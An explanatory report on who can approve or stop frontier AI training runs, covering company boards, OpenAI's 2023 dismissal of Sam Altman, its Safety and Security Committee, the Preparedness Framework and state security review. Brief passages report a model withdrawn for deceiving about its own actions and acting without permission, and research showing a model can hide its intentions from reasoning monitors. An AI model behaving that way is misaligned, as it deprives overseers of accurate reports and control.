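# Who decides whether a frontier AI training run goes ahead: company boards and national security bodies

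## The decisions behind a training run and the people who could stop it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Each model is produced by one or more training runs. A training run is one continuous computation that creates or changes a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine how it responds. Formal authority to approve a run starts with the company's board of directors, and a state can add its own powers on national security grounds. In practice, the decision is made over a year or more, and many of the people who shape it are neither board members nor government officials.

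Training has two main stages. The first, pretraining, takes the most time and money, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and has it predict what comes next. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or finding a fact online, often with tools. A scoring procedure grades each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One base model can go through many RL runs.

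The risks during training also differ by stage. A model only makes predictions in pretraining, but in an RL run it takes actions, sometimes on a machine that can reach the internet, so it can do harm before it is released.

### The five decision points

Someone can stop a model at any of five stages, but stopping it at a later stage prevents less. The stages are buying computing power, starting training, continuing or expanding the run, using the model inside the company, and releasing it.

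Companies buy computing power long before they train anything with it. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, public since 26 October 2026, describes such purchases in unusual detail. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic bought its current capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and the deals it names total roughly $800 billion by the outlet's own sum, which mixes fixed minimums, caps and estimates. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave those two contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is easier to leave, since either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential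 draft, reported at least $518 billion in planned spending, about 80% of which Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) repeats that figure but warns that the two totals rest on different bases.

Refusing to buy computing power is the most powerful way to stop training, because a company cannot train a model without chips, but it is also the least specific. Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus quoted by Tom's Hardware, and does not disclose how it divides that resource between training, research and customers. Directors who approve a supply contract therefore approve general capacity, and decisions about particular models come later. Once they have signed, turning down a particular run saves almost none of the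 money. The chips could still be used, because Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it has. The disadvantage of refusing a run at that stage is mostly that the company loses time to competitors.

A company that decides not to start a training run loses no finished work. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with safety progress by then. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News reports that smaller research runs are continuing during the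 delay and will make up part of the lost time.

Anthropic had told investors much the same in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company listed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights (its parameters, stored as files) from theft, and warned that pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind its rivals. The word "halts" in the headline is misleading, because Anthropic postponed the start of training rather than interrupting it. Investors showed no sign of alarm at the November announcement. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but index funds had to buy the stock at the same close, so the price is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

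Stopping a run already under way is more disruptive than preventing it from starting, but less work is lost than one might expect. Developers save copies of the parameters at intervals, and a paused run can resume from the latest copy. At this point, only staff can act fast enough. OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026. Its automated monitors watch RL runs that involve tools and pass likely breaches of critical security boundaries to the safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that those teams must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by whatever it covers. Boards cannot convene in half an hour, so directors can influence such a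 decision only by insisting beforehand on the rule and on the authority of the people who apply it. Companies have more time to deliberate when scaling up, since they can hold back a large run while they gather evidence from smaller ones.

Once a run ends, somebody could copy or steal the weights, and staff can use the model to help develop its successor. That second possibility has become important enough to make internal use a separate decision. Researchers from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, the Associated Press reported. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a waiting rule that Anthropic has since adopted. For 14 days after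 training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. Refusing internal use slows the next model but does not protect the current one from theft.

Outsiders can see a refusal most easily at the release stage. In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and pressed on with tasks without asking permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The refusal withheld that version from customers for a time, but OpenAI kept the base model and hoped to put it through further RL runs. By 26 November, the company had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (thezvi,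 *AI #196*). Amodei has written that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June 2026 probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### A worked example: one month and $175 million

Round numbers for a hypothetical run give a rough estimate of how much time anyone has to intervene. Legislators usually measure the scale of training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The hypothetical run takes 10^26 FLOP, the size above which the US government for a while required developers to report. It uses 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. The estimate uses 40% of that peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

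- Speed: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
- Duration: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
- Cost at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour: 100,000 chips × 694 hours × $2.50, or about $175 million.

The price is the least certain of these assumptions. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on rental rates, cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and near $3 by August. Nebius, a cloud company, charges $4.50 for on-demand use from October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At those rates, the same run would cost between about $140 million and $310 million. The number of chips hardly affects the cost, but it changes the duration. Twice as many chips would finish in about two weeks if they worked as efficiently.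 A run ten times larger on the original 100,000 chips would take more than nine months. The estimate leaves out salaries, data and the many trial runs that come before the main one.

Even so, $175 million is small compared with the supply contracts. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, so the whole example costs less than two days of payments under that one agreement. A board that must approve large expenditures might vote on the supply contract and never see the run as a separate item.

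A board that meets every quarter could hold one meeting before a training run has a start date and the next after the run has finished, and governments are no faster. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House and six companies agreed on 3 December 2026 on dates for implementing a voluntary AI accord, and that the companies said they would aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Two 29-day training runs would fit into the 59 days between those dates.

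A company that buys chips a year or more ahead also plans its models well ahead, so a reviewer with access to those plans would still have months to assess them. Review is difficult for anyone who hears about the run only when it starts.

### The people inside and around the company

In most American companies, the board of directors has the final legal say over management and decides how much to use that power. Under the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. It appoints and removes the chief executive, approves the largest commitments, and delegates the rest. Delaware law has no special rule for training runs, so unless the company's charter or policies provide otherwise, starting one is an ordinary business decision that the chief executive can make or delegate. Courts rarely second-guess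 directors who inform themselves and act in good faith, so a board may lawfully reject a profitable run that it thinks is dangerous or approve a risky one.

Boards delegate some of their work to committees of a few directors. Some committees can make binding decisions and others can only advise, so the exact wording of a committee's mandate matters. A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive, but this is poorly suited to stopping a single run.

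OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This gives directors more legal protection if they put safety ahead of revenue, but it does not require them to reject any particular training run. In Delaware, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

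Chief executives have more say than their formal position suggests, because they choose what reaches the board and when. Below them, research leads propose the size and timing of runs and are the first to see the results. A board or ministry that wants to overrule them usually depends on them for the facts.

Shareholders elect directors, so those who control the votes can ordinarily replace a board that refuses to do what they want. Companies sometimes change this arrangement with special classes of shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as giving its founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through one share they hold collectively, while a separate trust elects a majority of the directors. Investors without control have less power, but they can decline to put in more money or sell their shares.

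Cloud suppliers control the computing power that a training run needs, but they have mixed interests. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Together with Microsoft, they also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). The three companies increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s reading of the draft prospectus, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). They refused for commercial reasons, and Anthropic bought capacity elsewhere. A supplier that had doubts about a particular model would find it slow to withdraw under its contract. The SpaceXAI deal requires 90 days' notice, which is three times the length of the run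 in the example.

In government, regulators apply whatever rules exist. Intelligence agencies assess what a model could do in hostile hands and whether foreign spies could steal it. Defence ministries care about the same dangers, but they are also customers who can offer or withdraw contracts. Heads of government can direct all of these agencies and can also telephone a chief executive. In the United States, the bodies most closely involved are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, and the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that the director of national intelligence has led since October 2026.

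### Forms of security review

A security review is a state body's examination of a model or company for threats to national security. The mildest compulsory form is a reporting duty, which requires the company to tell the state that it plans a run or has finished one. This gives the state information and time to respond, but the company may carry on because the state has no right to refuse.

In voluntary testing, the company lets a government body examine a model, usually a finished one, under an agreement that either side can leave. Testers may learn a great deal, including things they would not find in a written report. The company decides what happens afterwards, unless the government has some other power over it.

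A licence reverses the default, so that the company may not train, or may not release, until an authority approves, and delay hurts the applicant instead of the reviewer. Medicines work this way in most countries. *AI #167*, by thezvi, reports that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, drew that parallel for AI in May 2026, while the White House was seeking an early look at new models and a say over their release. Thezvi regarded drug-style approval as the worst of the available options. Most such schemes concern release. A licence to train would serve a different aim, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls pacing, meaning influencing when AI systems above a given level of capability come into existence.

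States can also prohibit every training run above a certain size, or a single product from one company, without anyone first applying for approval. They can also compel a company to hand over a model, supply it on certain terms or keep working on it. Both powers require a legal basis that courts will accept and officials who know what to order. Compulsion affects who decides because a board that can reject its managers' plans may still be unable to refuse a government order.

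### Formal power, effective power and four questions

Formal power is a right to decide that is set out in a law, charter, contract or published policy. Effective power is the ability to learn of a decision in time, to refuse, and to make the refusal hold. A director who learns of a training run from the newspaper may have formal power but no effective power, and an engineer on a night shift may briefly have effective power. Four questions distinguish the two kinds of power, and they apply equally to company committees and intelligence agencies.

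A body that could stop a training run has to know about it in time, and Anthropic's delay shows how little outsiders can establish. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Insiders can miss things too. OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but its own research in 2025 found that a model that knows about such monitoring can learn to conceal its intentions, according to AFP in *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (ARY News, 2026).

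Documents show whether a body could lawfully refuse, and the answer often changes from one decision point to the next. A body with a clear right to block a release may have no standing when training starts. A right to be briefed or to give advice does not count as a right to refuse, however senior the people who hold it.

People who lose an argument over a training run can replace the directors who blocked it, take their knowledge to another company, find a different supplier, or propose the same run again next quarter. A refusal lasts if the body that made it controls something the run needs and nobody else will provide. It also stops only the company to which it applies. Amodei says he wants legislation because voluntary restraint by one developer leaves the others free. He proposes that the law require a risk assessment from every company before training, before internal use and before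 release.

A record of refusal is the best evidence that a board's power is real, but the absence of one is ambiguous. Executives may have dropped plans that they expected the board to reject, or nobody may ever have asked the board. Even when a refusal is known, the directors' role may be unclear. Amodei announced Anthropic's postponed run, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the scrapped release. Readers cannot tell from such announcements alone whether the directors made the decision, approved it, or heard about it afterwards.

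## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back. The episode left an unusually large amount of evidence about what the directors knew and did. Several of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder, filed against OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. After a three-week trial in 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

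### A nonprofit board in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital, and Microsoft became its largest investor and its supplier of computing power. The nonprofit's board remained the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities", according to OpenAI's (2023) announcement of the dismissal. Most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no shares. Investors did not elect the board, so they could not vote to remove it.

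OpenAI's board had six members in the autumn of 2023, so a majority required four votes. Three members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

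In an October 2025 deposition, reproduced in part in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He thought it impossible until departures left a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had also discussed the idea "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

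### The five days

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document ending Altman's employment, according to Field (2026) in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The board announced his dismissal the next day, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. It gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chair, and although the directors expected him to stay with the company, he resigned within hours. Three other staff members, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, also resigned that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

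Over the weekend the directors briefly considered merging OpenAI with a competitor, Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board of the proposal, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. The directors then spoke on a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei, who raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the merger, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive".

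The directors were also negotiating with Altman. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages about his chances of returning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to an arrangement that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already rejected. Instead, the board issued a statement standing by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear soon threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

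The American Bazaar reported Nadella's testimony that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues. Microsoft then offered a job to every OpenAI employee. More than 750 of them, out of a staff that press reports at the time put at about 770, signed a letter threatening to quit and join the new subsidiary. Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

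Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they were unlikely to pay that much if its researchers left. The sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but it is impossible to tell from the signatures how much the money mattered compared with loyalty to him or anger at the board. Sutskever, who also held shares, testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing them.

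On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new members: Bret Taylor, a software executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not get his seat back at first, and the new board promised an independent review of the events. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, according to the messages to staff that OpenAI published. Altman wrote in his message that the company had not lost a single employee.

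### What the directors knew about the models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board first. Toner said so publicly in a May 2024 interview, covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). At the trial, she repeated under oath that she had learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", as reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time of the launch, testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about it. Zilis has close ties to Musk, whose lawyers called her as a witness, but Toner had given much the same account two years earlier. ChatGPT was largely an existing model with some further training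 for conversation, so the board had mainly been left out of a decision about release, not training.

Their other known complaints about models also concerned release and involved the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint panel through which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed new models before deployment. Toner testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists that deployment among the "red flags" that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

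*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports a separate dispute over the DSB. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the board. Sutskever's memo seems to describe the same incident and names the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, however, Sutskever admitted that he had never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was at issue. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had believed Murati, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

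The directors therefore had serious allegations but had checked few of them. Sutskever's memo named several people they might want to interview, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing them. No witness in the published testimony describes a vote on a training run. That may be partly because of what the lawyers asked, since Musk's case was about OpenAI's mission and money.

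### Candour, safety and the WilmerHale review

Many commentators assumed that the directors wanted to slow AI down. The business school IMD's *The future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity* called the outcome an own goal for that reason. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) also mentions AI safety as a reason people gave for the dismissal.

The law firm WilmerHale reached a different conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. A committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, had hired the firm in December 2023. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the previous board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board's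 announcement had given its reasons accurately, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", although Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him.

The review has limits. The committee's two members got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and the public received only a short summary. Zilis testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he was too removed from the investigation to judge. He also had reason to be cautious, since he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

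On the central point, though, the testimony from people who wanted Altman gone agrees with the review. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that involved honesty and "resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". The DSB incidents also fit this account, because a chief executive who misreports a safety review gives his board reason to distrust him, whether or not the model is dangerous. The directors could object to being misled about GPT-4 without wanting anyone to stop training its successor. The episode therefore tested whether the board could remove a chief executive, and only indirectly whether it could stop a training run.

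### Did investors and staff defeat the board?

The usual explanation for Altman's return is that the directors had the law on their side, but the company's investors and employees had more power. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise attributes his return to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to an irreplaceable workforce.

The trial evidence mostly supports this view. Microsoft had no vote, but it could offer employees who quit both jobs and the large amount of computing power they needed to continue their research, which made their threat to leave believable. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", and took him to mean complete control. "Complete control" overstates Microsoft's position, since it also depended on OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Nadella called the decision to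 invest a "one-way door", and he testified that a mass departure would have been bad for Microsoft too. He had good reason to prefer Altman's return to OpenAI over an expensive new subsidiary.

Another explanation is that the directors lost because they handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they acted in a hurry and did not warn important stakeholders, hold a full inquiry or let Altman respond. It also found that they had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way". Nadella said the directors never explained themselves to him, and he called the affair "amateur city", according to The American Bazaar.

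A better explanation would probably have helped, but Murati's behaviour suggests that it might not have been enough. She had supplied much of the evidence and told Altman by text that the directors had taken her through all their reasons, yet she still wanted him back. At the trial she said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that nobody could trust the board's process. Toner complained that Murati had never told her own team about her part in the dismissal. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." If Murati and Sutskever had publicly defended the decision from the first day, fewer employees might have signed the letter. Secrecy had helped the board dismiss Altman, but it also left the directors without visible allies inside the company.

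The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned without board seats, D'Angelo stayed on, and an outside firm investigated. Less than four months later, after the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman, gave him back his seat and added three new directors. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up a whistleblower hotline and created more committees. The measures announced with the review did not mention training runs. The board added a safety and security committee in May 2024.

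Legal scholars have drawn almost opposite lessons from the dismissal. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued that clever corporate structures "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", as quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). He thought it would be too late for a board to shut down AI once it had become uncontrollable. His Harvard colleagues Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry that boards like OpenAI's are too powerful. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), they warn that unelected directors can override shareholders in pursuit of a social mission, and they compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

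Fried and Reiter are right that the directors had legal freedom to act, since four of them dismissed the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups without asking its investors. Tallarita's doubts that such a board can make its decisions last were also justified. The events provide less evidence about his larger claim that governments would do better, because no government tried to intervene.

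### The four questions applied to the 2023 board

The directors were poorly informed. They depended on executives to tell them about products, and a training run is harder for a part-time director to notice than a public launch. Sutskever recalled that Toner and McCauley did not attend every board meeting in person and that he saw little of them between meetings. The directors may have known about particular runs from board papers, but the testimony does not establish this.

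OpenAI's board had a strong legal right to refuse a training run. It governed all of OpenAI's activities and could dismiss the chief executive, so it could also have told him not to start a run, or to stop one already under way. It did not need Microsoft's consent or a finding that the model was dangerous.

Enforcing a decision to block a training run would have been much harder than making it. Sutskever testified that when executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that this would betray its mission, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But losing the company would not have stopped the research, because hundreds of employees could have continued it at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. A board that blocked a single run would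 have faced the same danger if enough employees had objected. Employees might have tolerated a delay more easily than the loss of a popular leader, but the directors never tested that.

Neither the published testimony nor WilmerHale's summary mentions a training run that OpenAI's directors rejected. The board's best-known decision was to dismiss Altman, and its successors endorsed his return.

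## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its powers on paper

OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after the old board dismissed Altman and took him back. At first the committee could only give advice. According to SD Times' *OpenAI forms new Safety and Security Committee*, its leaders were Altman and three outside directors: Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Five OpenAI employees were also members, so including Altman, people who worked for the company held six of the nine seats. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and report to the full board. When OpenAI announced the committee, it also said it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", so the committee could not advise on whether to start that run.

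In September 2024 OpenAI turned the group into an independent committee of the board. Altman and the other employees left it, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board in August, took over as chair. OpenAI said that managers would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee could delay a launch until they had dealt with its concerns. The board defined the committee's authority in a resolution dated 15 September, which OpenAI has not published.

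### The attorneys general's conditions

Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that might have left the committee with little to oversee. The business would have become a typical public benefit corporation, alongside a separate charity. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal and AI policy groups against the plan, the charity would have had no explicit role in AI safety. But the nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object. Under pressure from them, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new company. The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025 and gave Microsoft a 27% stake, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

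The California Attorney General (2025) set out the state's conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Delaware's conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which describes the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues". Under both documents, the SSC stays at the foundation, outside the company. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the release would be allowed under OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

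The conditions also give the SSC's chair a right to information. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He must receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. These rights do not help him learn anything that managers have not told the directors.

On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to California's memorandum. This is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. A director could not lawfully vote to skip a safety measure on the grounds that it would cost too much revenue, but could still argue that OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit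 humanity requires it to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Neither document defines a safety and security question, so managers might present a new training run as an ordinary research decision.

The attorneys general can act on breaches. California can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the SSC's authority.

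### Release or training?

The published text gives the SSC an express right to stop a release, but not a training run. California's memorandum refers to "model development and deployment" when describing what the committee oversees, but only to release when describing what it may halt. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role" (KPBS, 2025). He too described its powers as control over safety procedures and a right to halt releases.

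Another clause may go further by requiring the company and the foundation to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Since the committee's remit includes development, a dangerous training run could count as such an action, and the company would then need the SSC's approval before starting it. The memorandum says this right should match the practice before the restructuring. Neither that practice nor the contract is public, though California was entitled to a copy of the contract.

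The SSC can probably set conditions for training, such as better monitoring or more isolated machines, and delay a run until it meets them. Whether it can forbid a run outright depends on the unpublished contract. The foundation's full board appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but removing directors would be a slow way to stop a single run.

### The expert panel on AGI

OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft, announced on the same day as the restructuring, required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Previously, OpenAI's board had the authority to decide this.

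Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore could not end these obligations simply by declaring AGI. The panel had no say over training. Its work would begin only once OpenAI made a declaration, so OpenAI could build a system it regarded as AGI without consulting the panel.

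### How a decision moves through the Preparedness Framework

Most of OpenAI's safety decisions start well below the board, under a company policy called the *Preparedness Framework*. The version dated 15 April 2025 covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

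Decisions about deploying a frontier model begin with automated tests, which OpenAI's staff run to estimate whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. They use a version that almost never refuses requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report. The framework also covers some systems that only employees use. OpenAI tests a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest the model could cause severe harm before release.

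The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group examines a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment. Its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

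OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The group cannot "filibuster", so leaders can decide without it.

Oversight by the SSC is the last step. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require executives to wait for the committee, so it may be reviewing something they have already done. The approval right in California's memorandum would be a stronger power than review if it gives the committee a vote before the company acts.

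### Why the Critical level binds development

The framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous. A model at the Critical level could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish using connected equipment, without human intervention |
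| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months |

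OpenAI can continue developing a High model as long as it has suitable security controls, and most other safeguards only have to be ready when it deploys the model. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. For all three kinds of capability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

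The stricter rule addresses harmful actions during RL runs and theft of the weights, which are dangers even before release. Both are far more serious with a model that can break into well-protected systems, and filters on customers' requests would not prevent either.

The rule still leaves OpenAI in charge, because its leaders have the final say on the advisory group's findings and the company writes the standard for resuming development. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

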